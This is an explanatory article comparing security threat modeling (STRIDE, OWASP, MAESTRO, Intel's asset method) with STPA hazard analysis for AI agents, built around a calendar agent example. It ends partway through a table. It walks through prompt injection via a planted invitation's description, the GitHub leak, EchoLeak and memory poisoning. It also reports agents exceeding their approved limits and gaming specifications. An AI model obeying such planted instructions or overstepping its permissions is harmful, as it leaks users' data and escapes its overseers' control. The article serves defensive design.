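# Threat modeling and accident-based hazard analysis for AI agents: what each finds and what each misses

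## Two ways to look for what can go wrong with an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps toward a goal and carry them out through tools such as email, files or code. Companies use agents to handle bookings, analyze customer data and write software. An agent acts on real systems, often without a person approving each step, so its mistakes take effect immediately. The US standards agency NIST (2026) asked the public early that year for advice on how to develop and deploy agents securely.

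Engineers have two established ways to look for problems in a design before they happen. Security engineers use threat modeling, in which they diagram the system, list the ways someone could attack it and choose countermeasures. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, in which they decide which outcomes are unacceptable and look for conditions that could cause them. Both methods began outside AI, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same agent.

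### The agent loop and a calendar agent

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which contains the user's request, the earlier steps and any data that has come in. It then plans and decides whether to call a tool, which is a function such as one that sends an email. If it calls one, the tool runs, its result is added to the context, and the loop starts again. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, draw attention to the step where the result enters the context. From then on, the result can influence everything the model does, including which tool it calls next and what it passes to that tool.

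This is why the harm so often comes from a combination of steps. In a GitHub case that Doshi and colleagues cite, an agent read files from a private code repository and then published their contents in a public one. Reading files and publishing changes are both ordinary work for a coding agent, but doing one after the other with the same data caused a leak. Someone had used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

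The main example in the same paper is smaller and has no attacker. A calendar agent's only job is to resolve any scheduling conflict after each edit to the user's calendar and notify the participants. It has one tool that lists all events with their details, one that changes an event's details, and one that sends an email to an address. The user enters an "STD treatment appointment" for noon to 1 PM the next day. The agent finds a one-hour work meeting with Bob at noon and asks whether to move it to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals details of the medical appointment.

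Doshi and colleagues invented this case as an illustration, but it could easily happen. Every tool worked as its programmer intended. The user consented to a new meeting time, but not to the wording of an email. The model had the private reason for the change because the listing tool returns every event with its details.

A second model could check outgoing mail for sensitive content, but Doshi and colleagues object that a developer would have to foresee the problem before adding the check. The second model might also fail to infer from an appointment's title that it is private, or might block harmless mail. The same agent could also reschedule a high-priority meeting, or overwrite or delete an important event. Each of these failures would need its own patch, so developers need a systematic way to find them in advance.

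### Loss, hazard, threat and vulnerability

The safety terms used here come from a handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). A loss involves something stakeholders value and can be any outcome they find unacceptable, such as death or injury, damaged property, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. For the calendar agent, one loss is that colleagues learn about the user's medical treatment. Which losses are listed depends on which stakeholders the analyst asks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a study of risks at AI developers, defines six losses from the company's point of view, including lost revenue, lost reputation and the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or code.

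A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The engineers cannot control those, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. For the calendar agent, one hazard is an outgoing email that contains private event details its recipient has no right to see. The hazard has occurred even if the colleague never opens the email and no loss follows.

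A hazard has to be a state that the designers want the system never to enter. The agent's access to the calendar can lead to a leak, but it is not a hazard, because the agent needs that access to do its job, just as an aircraft needs to fly. "The model did not recognize the title as sensitive" is a cause of the hazard, and an analyst who records it as the hazard will tend to overlook the other causes.

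The classic source for the security terms is *The threats to our products*, a Microsoft memo by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999). They define a threat as any possible event that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, such as its files. A vulnerability is the characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit that vulnerability.

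Suppose an outsider sends the calendar agent's user an invitation whose description field contains an instruction to email the week's appointments to a certain address. The threat is disclosure of the calendar. The vulnerability is that the listing tool puts strangers' text in the same context as the user's instructions, and the agent also has a tool for sending email. The attack is sending the invitation, and the technique is prompt injection.

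Kohnfelder and Garg's definition covers occurrences "malicious or otherwise", so read literally, it makes the medical leak a threat too. In common use the word is narrower and means a way someone could make the system violate confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (only the right people can change it) or availability (the system works when people need it). This narrower sense separates the two traditions. The planted invitation and the medical appointment produce the same hazard, private details in an email to the wrong person, but only the invitation came from someone who wanted that result.

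### Two starting questions and where they come from

A threat modeler starts by asking who would attack the system, and how. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, advises anyone building or updating a system to consider how an intruder might attack it, and then to build in defenses. An analyst using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the safety method discussed here, starts by asking which losses must not occur. For the calendar agent, asking about attackers leads quickly to the planted invitation, while asking about losses leads to every route by which private details could reach an email, with or without an intruder.

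Much of the attacker-first tradition's present form comes from a memo by Kohnfelder and Garg that circulated inside Microsoft on 1 April 1999. They recommended that all product teams check their designs against six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The initials spell STRIDE. In Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE*, Adam Shostack, who later worked on the method at Microsoft, called the memo revolutionary because it was the first to structure the search for threats. A paper on smart cards that he wrote with Bruce Schneier at about the same time gave conclusions that experts had reached by thinking hard, whereas the memo gave ordinary product teams a way to find threats themselves. By 2008, when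 Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* appeared, the company had built threat modeling into the development process for all its products with significant security or privacy risks.

The loss-first tradition examined here rests on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an account of why accidents happen. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson introduced it in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, which argued that the usual picture of an accident as a chain of failures no longer fitted systems run by software. One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, just after the computer had released catalyst into the reactor and begun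 to increase the cooling water, a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. The software froze the controls, as specified, with the water still at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

No component had failed, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Leveson concluded that safety is a problem of control, and that accidents happen when nothing in a system's design or operation enforces the limits that keep it safe. The medical leak is similar, because all three tools worked but no rule governed what could pass from one to another. Leveson later explained the theory in the book *Engineering a Safer World*, and STPA is the analysis method based on that theory.

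Safety and security engineers also tend to treat likelihood differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that would occur by chance once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls the path to it. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case, while safety engineers, on this account, can often use probabilities estimated from past failures. This view of safety engineering fits older methods better than STPA, which includes worst-case conditions in its definition of a hazard. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, measures risk by how well the controls enforce the safety limits rather than by the probability of failure.

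STPA is based on a theory of accidents, but it can be used before any accident has happened. An analyst can begin when the system is only a concept, and Kohnfelder and Garg likewise meant STRIDE for the design phase. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a separate method, also built on STAMP, for accidents that have already happened. Leveson uses it on the 2014 explosion of a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Everyone there believed that a chemical used to warm up the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. An investigator who knows the outcome can trace that belief back through the organization, whereas an analyst working before deployment has to think of questioning it. It is therefore fairer to compare threat modeling with STPA than with CAST, since neither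 threat modeling nor STPA has the benefit of hindsight.

### Three kinds of harm

The value of an analysis depends on which harms it finds, and agents cause harm in at least three ways that require different work from the analyst.

In an attack, someone sets out to make the agent misbehave. The planted invitation is one case. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide to AI threat modeling from the security firm Bishop Fox, describes another, in which a company's flight-booking agent receives data from an airline's website with a hidden instruction to skip the company's approval steps. An attacker can also corrupt the data used to train the model. Some cases are borderline. Qi and colleagues point out that casual users sometimes give an AI system hostile input out of curiosity or for amusement.

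Unintended errors have no attacker behind them. The medical leak is one example. Bishop Fox gives a more ordinary one, in which people in different countries write the day and month in a different order and the agent books a correct-looking flight for the wrong date. Such an error can grow into a cascade, in which later steps or other agents pass on an ordinary mistake and enlarge it. Suppose the booking agent enters that flight in the user's calendar on 4 March instead of 3 April. The calendar agent finds conflicts on 4 March, moves the day's meetings and emails the attendees, whose own agents start rearranging their calendars. *Agent Security RFI* observes that with chatbots, a person had to copy text from one system to another. Agents can take each other's output directly, so a mistake can spread while nobody is looking. It can also spread inside a single agent. *A Survey of Agentic AI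 and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a model of agent risk with four layers (perception, reasoning, action and memory) in which a failure in one carries over into others.

Self-initiated harm is a harmful act that an agent takes in pursuit of its task, with no attacker directing it and no component broken. The calendar agent would cause such harm if it resolved a difficult conflict by overwriting the entry for a board meeting. The medical leak also involved no attacker or broken component, but it differs because disclosing the appointment did nothing to resolve the conflict. NIST lists self-initiated harm among the security risks of agents, along with hostile data and corrupted models. Its examples are models that pursue the wrong objective or engage in specification gaming, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose.

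AI developers have reported agents that exceeded their approved limits. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the agent's surroundings allowed the out-of-scope act to take effect. That proportion probably overstates how often such attempts succeed, since an attempt that a permission check stops is less likely to end up in an incident report. The audit still gives an analyst two places to look, the agent's behavior and the permissions around it.

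Engineers disagree about where to start looking for these harms. Some would start from the attacker, because an intruder will look for the weakest part of a design and the defenders should find it first. Others would start from the loss, because a leaked medical appointment hurts the user equally whether or not anyone meant to leak it. Still others would do both in one analysis. Leveson considers this possible within STPA, since its scenarios can include both deliberate and accidental causes of a loss.

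## The case for starting from the attacker

Threat modeling is a procedure for finding a design's weakest points. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) reduces it to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Teams can choose which techniques they use to answer these questions. Microsoft's techniques are the best known, and the newer methods for AI agents are meant to fix the shortcomings of Microsoft's.

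### From a diagram to a list of threats

Engineers usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the designers' control), processes (running code), data stores (such as files and databases) and data flows (the arrows along which information moves). Security engineers add trust boundaries, which are lines between parts that run with different privileges. In his 2008 paper on Microsoft's practice, Shostack writes that a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements. Microsoft chose these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because many attacks on software follow the flow of data.

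A poor diagram can hide threats, so Hernan and colleagues give rules for spotting poor diagrams. Their example is a system that collects sales files from a company's salespeople and analyzes them in a central database. The first draft shows data entering the database but nobody reading it. In reality somebody must read it, and that person could leak it, so the diagram needs a reader. They also redraw everything on the salespeople's side of the trust boundary as external entities with no inner detail. Even if the company wrote the program on a salesperson's laptop, an attacker can use a different program.

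The analyst checks each element against the STRIDE threats that usually affect its kind. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six threats. Data stores that hold logs are also open to repudiation, because a person who can delete a log can deny what it recorded. Hernan and Michael Howard derived these pairings from an unpublished analysis of past security flaws. Shostack says the pairings focus on problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expects other organizations to extend or replace them.

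Each threat violates a property the designers want, and that property suggests a defense. Information disclosure, for example, violates confidentiality, which designers often protect with cryptography. A team can also remove the risky feature, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. Microsoft taught its engineers to redesign first, then to use a standard defense such as an access control list, and to invent their own only with caution. In slides for a talk, Shostack (2008) tells teams to finish by checking that the diagram still matches the finished code, that they have covered at least every element touching a trust boundary, and that each defense works.

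### The calendar agent under STRIDE

The following threat model of the calendar agent is an illustration, not a published analysis. It assumes that invitations from outside appear in the calendar automatically and that the developer logs every tool call.

The diagram's three external entities are the user, the outsiders who send invitations, and the people who receive the agent's emails. Its five processes are the calendar service, the agent (the program that runs the model) and three tools, which list events, change events and send email. Its three data stores are the calendar, the model's context and the log. Even without the data flows, these elements produce 46 combinations of element and threat: 30 for the processes, 6 for the external entities and 10 for the stores.

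Trust boundaries are harder to draw. The obvious choice is a single boundary around the user's account, which invitations cross coming in and emails cross going out. The flow from the calendar to the model's context is then entirely inside the boundary. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar flow in the sales system. They say a strict theorist would skip it because the designers trust everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathize with both views and suggest giving such flows less attention than exposed ones.

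That would be a mistake for the calendar agent, because a stranger's invitation is still text written by a stranger after the calendar has stored it. A second trust boundary belongs between the calendar and the context. An analyst who draws it has to ask how someone could tamper with what crosses it, and so finds the planted invitation.

The table lists the main threats.

| Element | Threat | How it could happen | Countermeasure |
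|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider sending an invitation | Spoofing | The invitation carries the name of the user's manager, so the agent moves other meetings to make room | Have the calendar service verify senders and label those it cannot verify |
| User | Repudiation | The user denies having approved a change, and nobody can show otherwise | Log each approval with the tool call that followed |
| Calendar | Tampering | A colleague with editing rights alters an event, and the agent rearranges the day around it | Limit editing rights and keep a history of changes |
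| Flow from calendar to context | Tampering | An invitation's description contains instructions, and the model follows them | Have the listing tool leave out text written by outsiders |
| Flow from email tool to recipients | Information disclosure | An email contains event details that its recipient has no right to see | Restrict emails to a fixed template with the meeting's old and new times |
| Log | Information disclosure | Staff who maintain the agent read users' appointments in the log | Record event numbers instead of titles |
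| Agent | Denial of service | A flood of overlapping invitations keeps the agent busy resolving conflicts | Run the agent only for events the user has accepted |
| Agent | Elevation of privilege | An outsider with no rights over the account gets the agent to move meetings or send email from it | Require the user's approval for each change, and enforce this outside the model |
| Email tool | Spoofing | An outsider gets the agent to send colleagues a message that seems to come from the user | Mark the agent's emails as automatic |

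A single planted invitation can involve several of these threats. It tampers with the context, lets its sender use the agent's privileges and leads to information disclosure. Hernan and colleagues welcome this overlap and advise analysts not to worry about which label fits best.

The leak of the medical appointment had no attacker, but it also fits the table, under the flow from the email tool to recipients. Whether an analyst would find it depends on how they read "information disclosure". If they take it to mean interception, they would propose encrypting the email, which would still deliver the appointment to the user's colleagues. An analyst who asks what each recipient should see would instead propose the fixed template, which stops both the accidental leak and the attack.

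### Attack trees and ATLAS

Analysts draw an attack tree to show how an attacker would combine threats, which a table of separate threats does not do. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that would achieve it branch out below. Some steps are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others must all succeed.

Suppose an outsider wants to obtain the week's appointments. The attack succeeds only if the outsider's text enters the context, the model follows it, and the email tool sends the appointments to the outsider's address. The text can enter through an event's title or its description, so blocking descriptions alone does not keep it out. The developer cannot guarantee how the model will react to the text, so the email tool is the most reliable place for a defense. A rule that lets the tool write only to participants in the affected meeting fails unless the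 developer also restricts what the email can contain, because the outsider sent the invitation and is therefore a participant.

Hernan and colleagues use ready-made trees as prompts. In the sales system, one tree led them to ask whether a data flow had any protection against repeated messages. That question led them to an attack they had overlooked, in which a salesperson submits the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii.

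Analysts can also use a catalog of known attacks. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains one for AI systems called ATLAS, which groups techniques by stage, from reconnaissance to exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes how a defender picks an attack from the catalog and looks for a vulnerability in the product that would permit each step. The attack is possible if the defender finds one for every step.

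### What agents add

Hernan and colleagues admitted that analyzing a system piece by piece leaves a gap, because they could not show that components that each resist spoofing will still resist it when combined. This gap matters more with agents, where harm often comes from a combination of permitted steps.

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a guide based on his own security reviews, Schneider (2026) checks a company's AI assistant one component at a time. Mailbox access requires authentication, a filter screens retrieved documents, access controls protect the model, and each tool checks permissions, so every component passes. An attacker's email can still influence what the assistant retrieves, shift its plan and lead it to send data out through tools that work as designed. EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, allowed an attack of this kind without any click from the victim.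 Schneider therefore applies STRIDE to the whole path of an attack, tracing it through inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. His component review is a constructed example, so it shows that analysts can miss such attacks, but not how often they do.

Shostack warns about the opposite mistake. Analysts who fear missing threats that arise from combinations tend to model more and more of the system, and the team can act on a shrinking share of what they find. Tracing whole paths is manageable with three tools and one calendar, but his warning applies more strongly to a company whose agents deal with other companies' agents.

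Others have responded by writing longer checklists. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), from a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, catalogs threats specific to agents. It treats STRIDE as too rooted in traditional vulnerabilities to use unchanged. Instead, it examines what each part of a typical agent offers an attacker, with particular attention to memory and tools. An attacker who corrupts an agent's memory can influence its later decisions. An agent with several tools may chain them in ways that get around the restrictions on each. The paper also describes the confused deputy problem, in which a person tricks an agent into using rights that the agent has and the person lacks.

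The first version of the catalog listed 15 threats, which MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* reproduces. Identity spoofing, repudiation, resource overload, privilege compromise and code attacks resemble STRIDE's categories. Memory poisoning, goal manipulation and poisoned messages between agents work through what the model reads, and tool misuse covers harm done with permitted tools. Three more threats involve people. Reviewers can face so many requests that they stop checking them, users can trust an agent's answers too much, and attackers can exploit groups of agents through crafted requests. The rest are cascading hallucinations, misaligned or deceptive behavior, and rogue agents. Fidelis Security, a vendor, counts 17 threats, so a later edition may have added two.

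The entry on overloaded reviewers shows a weakness in the STRIDE table above. Requiring the user's approval for each change is a good defense if the agent asks twice a day, but if it asks forty times, the user will start approving without reading, and an attacker can hide a harmful change among the routine ones.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) announced a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose reviewers included people from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. It covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The Top 10 adds an entry for supply chains, which the longer catalog left to another OWASP list, and drops the entries for resource overload and repudiation,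 both long-standing STRIDE concerns. A team that used only the Top 10 could overlook the flood of invitations and the disputed approval, so teams should use it as a supplement to STRIDE.

MAESTRO, which Huang (2025) describes in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance), divides the technology around an agent into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability (monitoring), security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst works through the threats to each layer and then considers how the layers affect one another. Huang objects that STRIDE has no categories for poisoned training data or for inputs designed to fool a model, and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents.

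The layers help most with parts that the designer of a small agent would probably leave out of the diagram. The calendar agent's developer did not train the model and may not have written the software that runs the loop, but an attacker could have corrupted either. The *Threat Taxonomy* adds the danger that a supplier changes a tool's description after the customer has approved it. Covering all of this requires a long checklist. OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO's additions for agents, but did not adopt the framework, partly because full methodologies can deter newcomers.

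### Intel's asset-centric method

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel think that longer lists of attacks create problems for defenders. A defender who works from ATLAS has to reexamine the product for every new attack and needs to see inside every system that produced part of it, but few companies can see how a supplier trained its model. The Intel researchers propose analyzing the product's assets once and reusing the result.

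They distinguish eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). For each asset, the defender records which of nine capabilities an adversary could have over it. Four are levels of read access, from seeing the whole asset to observing only that someone uses it, and four are levels of write access, from changing anything at will to adding material without being able to read the rest. The ninth is the ability to block access to the asset.

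The paper calls adding without reading "contribute" and describes it as especially common and damaging in AI. The planted invitation fits this term exactly. The outsider fully controls the invitation's description but cannot see the user's request or the other events. Because the description is one part of the model's input, the outsider can only contribute to the input as a whole, but that is enough to influence the output. An analyst using STRIDE would write "tampering" both for this and for an intruder who can rewrite the entire context, although the two require different defenses.

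The defender then compares the recorded capabilities with a library that lists the minimum capabilities each attack requires. An attack is in scope if the adversary could obtain all of those capabilities or stronger ones. For example, a backdoor attack on a filter for offensive advertisements requires an attacker who can both contribute training images that contain a hidden pattern and add that pattern to a later advertisement. When researchers discover a new attack, the defender adds its requirements to the library and repeats the comparison without examining the product again. For parts from outside suppliers, the defender records assumptions and justifies them with evidence such as the supplier's reputation or documents about the part's origin.

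Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also apply the method to an agent that writes Rust code. An attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as one the company uses internally, then prompts the agent to add that name to a project without saying which registry to use. The build tool downloads the public package and runs the attacker's code. The recommended defenses include human approval for such additions and a build tool that always uses the company's private registry. The method's own designers produced both this example and a second one, a document-search system. The two examples show that an analyst can apply the method to agents, but not that it finds more than STRIDE or ATLAS would.

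### Why security teams favor the method

The central argument is that an attacker can deliberately cause a failure that would almost never happen by chance. Hernan and colleagues add that attackers spend more time looking for flaws than designers imagine. The calendar agent might handle ten thousand ordinary invitations correctly, but this would reveal little about whether an attacker could keep rewriting an invitation until it caused a failure.

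A second advantage is that threat modeling produces work that developers know how to do. Shostack recommends treating threats as bugs and countermeasures as features. A tester can send an invitation with an instruction in its description and check whether the listing tool withholds that text. Auditors can use the results too. Schneider reports that in May 2026 OWASP mapped its agentic Top 10 to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. One of its requirements is to prevent unauthorized actions, and the evidence for meeting it includes the settings that determine which services an agent can reach. But OWASP found eight gaps in the standard and warns that a relevant requirement may not be sufficient.

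The method also suits the staff that companies already have. Shostack describes Microsoft's process as meant for engineers with a little security expertise, and guesses that most of its users had at most two hours of training in the previous few years. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues want specialists to contribute without learning each other's fields. For example, a hardware expert can report that a fault would let an attacker briefly alter a model's weights, and the attack library then shows which AI attacks this permits.

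Some specialists expect threat modeling to extend to AI systems that attack their own infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked this work fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Several of the report's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its users. Hernan and colleagues say that in nearly every case, Microsoft teams found a design problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. They were describing their employer's process and had no comparison group, and they concede that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he said he was claiming only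 that they were useful.

### Whether threat modelers really start from the attacker

"Attacker-first" describes these methods only loosely. Microsoft's procedure begins with a diagram of the software and Intel's with a list of assets, and neither requires describing an attacker. Shostack has long opposed telling engineers to "think like an attacker". He found that the advice meant nothing to many people, and suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see why. *Think Like An Attacker* (2008), a post on his blog Shostack + Friends, explains that Microsoft's new process started from the engineers' own design, which they could be expected to know. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* also defines the practice without mentioning attackers, as analyzing representations of a system for security and privacy concerns.

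Shostack also chose the wording "What can go wrong?" to widen the range of answers, and says that the four questions apply even to crossing a busy street. A team that takes him at his word could list the medical leak or the flight booked for the wrong date without naming an attacker. Some newer lists include such cases. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the Top 10's entry on tool misuse as covering ambiguous prompts as well as poisoned inputs, and Huang includes private data that leaks through a misconfigured monitoring dashboard.

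Analysts usually consider the attacker again when they decide what counts as a problem. OWASP describes threat modeling as analysis from an adversarial perspective. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* explains "what can go wrong" as the impact of malicious actors' successful attacks. In Microsoft's *Security Briefs*, an asset is something an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to others, and Intel's scale measures what an adversary can do. An analyst who judges problems this way may start from the system and still discard a danger because nobody would want to cause it.

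The charge that threat modelers look only for malice is therefore too strong, but it has a basis. They can find accidents with their diagrams and questions if they keep accidents on the list. A harder case is the agent that overwrites a board meeting to resolve a conflict. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data changing only in appropriate ways and only by appropriate people. The agent has permission to edit the calendar, so whether it violated integrity depends on whether the change was appropriate. The user could have told the analyst that board meetings must never move, but no step of STRIDE requires the analyst to ask.

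## The case for starting from the loss

STPA begins with a list of losses, so an analyst would first ask the user which meetings must never move. This order follows from STAMP, Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control.

### Control, feedback and the process model

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the theory with air traffic. If airlines flew any route whenever they liked, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 PM, even if each airline's schedule made sense by itself. Air traffic controllers prevent this by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact, so an engineer cannot tell whether the airspace is safe by inspecting one aircraft.

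A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses commands using a control algorithm, its way of making decisions, and a process model, its current picture of the process. A pilot's process model is a mental picture of the aircraft, while a program may keep its model in a few variables. If the process model is wrong, the controller can issue a harmful command even though every part of the system works.

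The Mars Polar Lander was lost this way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the landing. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 meters above the surface. The sensors, the software and the engines all met their specifications.

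Leveson argues that most losses involving software have causes of this kind. Unlike a valve, software does not wear out. In these losses, it does what its developers intended, but they made a wrong assumption about the process or overlooked a state it could enter. The calendar agent's medical leak fits this description because the model's context contained the appointment's title but nothing showing who was allowed to see it.

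### Methods that start from failing parts

Older safety methods focus on component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure forward to its effects. In fault tree analysis, they start from a loss and work backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A fault tree has the same "and" and "or" branches as an attack tree, with failures in place of an attacker's steps.

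In a typical chain of failures described by Leveson and Thomas, moisture enters a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can prevent the accident by stopping any one of these events, and they can estimate its probability if they know how often each event occurs.

This approach works when components fail independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions are close enough to true for older electromechanical systems. The assumptions become less reliable as systems grow more connected. One manufacturer calculated that a cell in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A separate system should have cleared the smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut power to that system.

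Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails at random, but software failures are systematic. A flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, until someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and similar hardware techniques do not suit machine-learning models, whose behavior is even harder to predict than ordinary software's.

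For the calendar agent, an engineer using FMEA would ask what happens if the listing tool returns nothing or the email tool sends a message twice. Those questions are useful, but they don't lead to the medical leak, because no tool failed. The engineer could add "the model discloses private details" as a failure of the model, but only after thinking of the leak some other way.

A chain of events also leaves room for arbitrary choices about what caused an accident. Leveson's example is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the navigation computer. That letter selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between the request and the keystroke, including the crew's failure to check the entry, charts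 that did not match the computer's database, and the lack of an international standard for such databases. Each explains the sequence, so the one an investigator settles on may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

CAST, the STAMP method for accidents that have already happened, requires investigators to look at all these parts of the system. According to 2016 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they record each component's safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the circumstances that explain them, and the flaws in the component's process model. Components include people and organizations. The notes use the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, as an example. Braden Brower's MIT thesis applies CAST to suicide and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of the USS George Washington. *What do applications of system thinking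 analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists STAMP and CAST among four widely used approaches to analyzing accidents as products of whole systems.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They helped develop STPA, and they cite a set of workshop presentations to support this claim. In 2026, Leveson wrote more cautiously that scientific comparisons were only beginning. The claim about cost is also disputed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labor-intensive and its cost as the main obstacle to wider use.

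### Losses and hazards for the calendar agent

STPA has four steps: defining losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and explaining how they could occur. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies all four to a research agent inside an AI company. Doshi and colleagues publish only a shortened analysis of the calendar agent. The longer analysis here is an illustration that uses their three tools, their stakeholders and some of the failures they mention.

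The analyst begins by asking stakeholders what they value and turning each answer into a loss. In Doshi and colleagues' examples, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Other participants value timely notice, so a delay in learning about changes is also a loss. A third loss in the illustration is that the user misses an important commitment.

The analyst then identifies system states that could lead to these losses:

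- **H-1:** An outgoing email contains private event details that its recipient has no right to see.
- **H-2:** A participant has the wrong time for a meeting.
- **H-3:** An event the user must attend is missing from the calendar, at the wrong time, or in conflict with another event.

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. They also tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list is meant to define what "unsafe" means. A developer could not check for "The agent sends an unsafe email", whereas H-1 describes an email that someone could recognize.

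The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint. H-1, for example, becomes the requirement that emails must not contain details their recipients have no right to see. The analyst waits to choose between a template, a filter and a more restricted listing tool, because an early choice could rule out a better design. Other constraints cover what must happen if prevention fails. For example, if a participant has the wrong time, the system must detect and correct the mistake before the meeting starts.

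### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram of commands and feedback. Controllers with more authority appear higher up, so commands go down and feedback goes up. Commands in the diagram may be disobeyed and feedback may be inaccurate, and the later steps examine what happens in those cases.

For the calendar agent, the developer and the user are at the top. The developer writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools. The user edits events and answers the agent's questions. The agent is in the middle, and the calendar and the other participants are at the bottom. The agent lists and changes events and sends emails. Its process model consists of the model's context and whatever the model learned in training.

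The diagram shows three problems before the analyst examines any commands. The user is best able to judge what is private but approves the new time without seeing the email, and so gets no feedback about what the agent will disclose. The agent can send email but has no tool for reading replies, so it will not find out if Bob answers that he cannot make 3 PM. The calendar also has several controllers. Colleagues with editing rights can change events while the agent is working, and the agent gets no notice that its list is out of date.

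A data-flow diagram would show most of the same parts, but an analyst using STRIDE applies its categories to flows that exist. Hernan and colleagues' rule about data with no reader catches some missing flows. An analyst drawing a control structure looks for missing feedback throughout, by asking what information each controller needs to do its job.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four possibilities. The controller can fail to give a command the situation requires, or give a command that causes a hazard. It can also give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it can stop a continuous command too soon or continue it too long. The table below applies these four possibilities to three tool calls. Italics mark failures based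 on risks or requirements in Doshi and colleagues' paper, which has no such table.

| Tool call | Not made | Made | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
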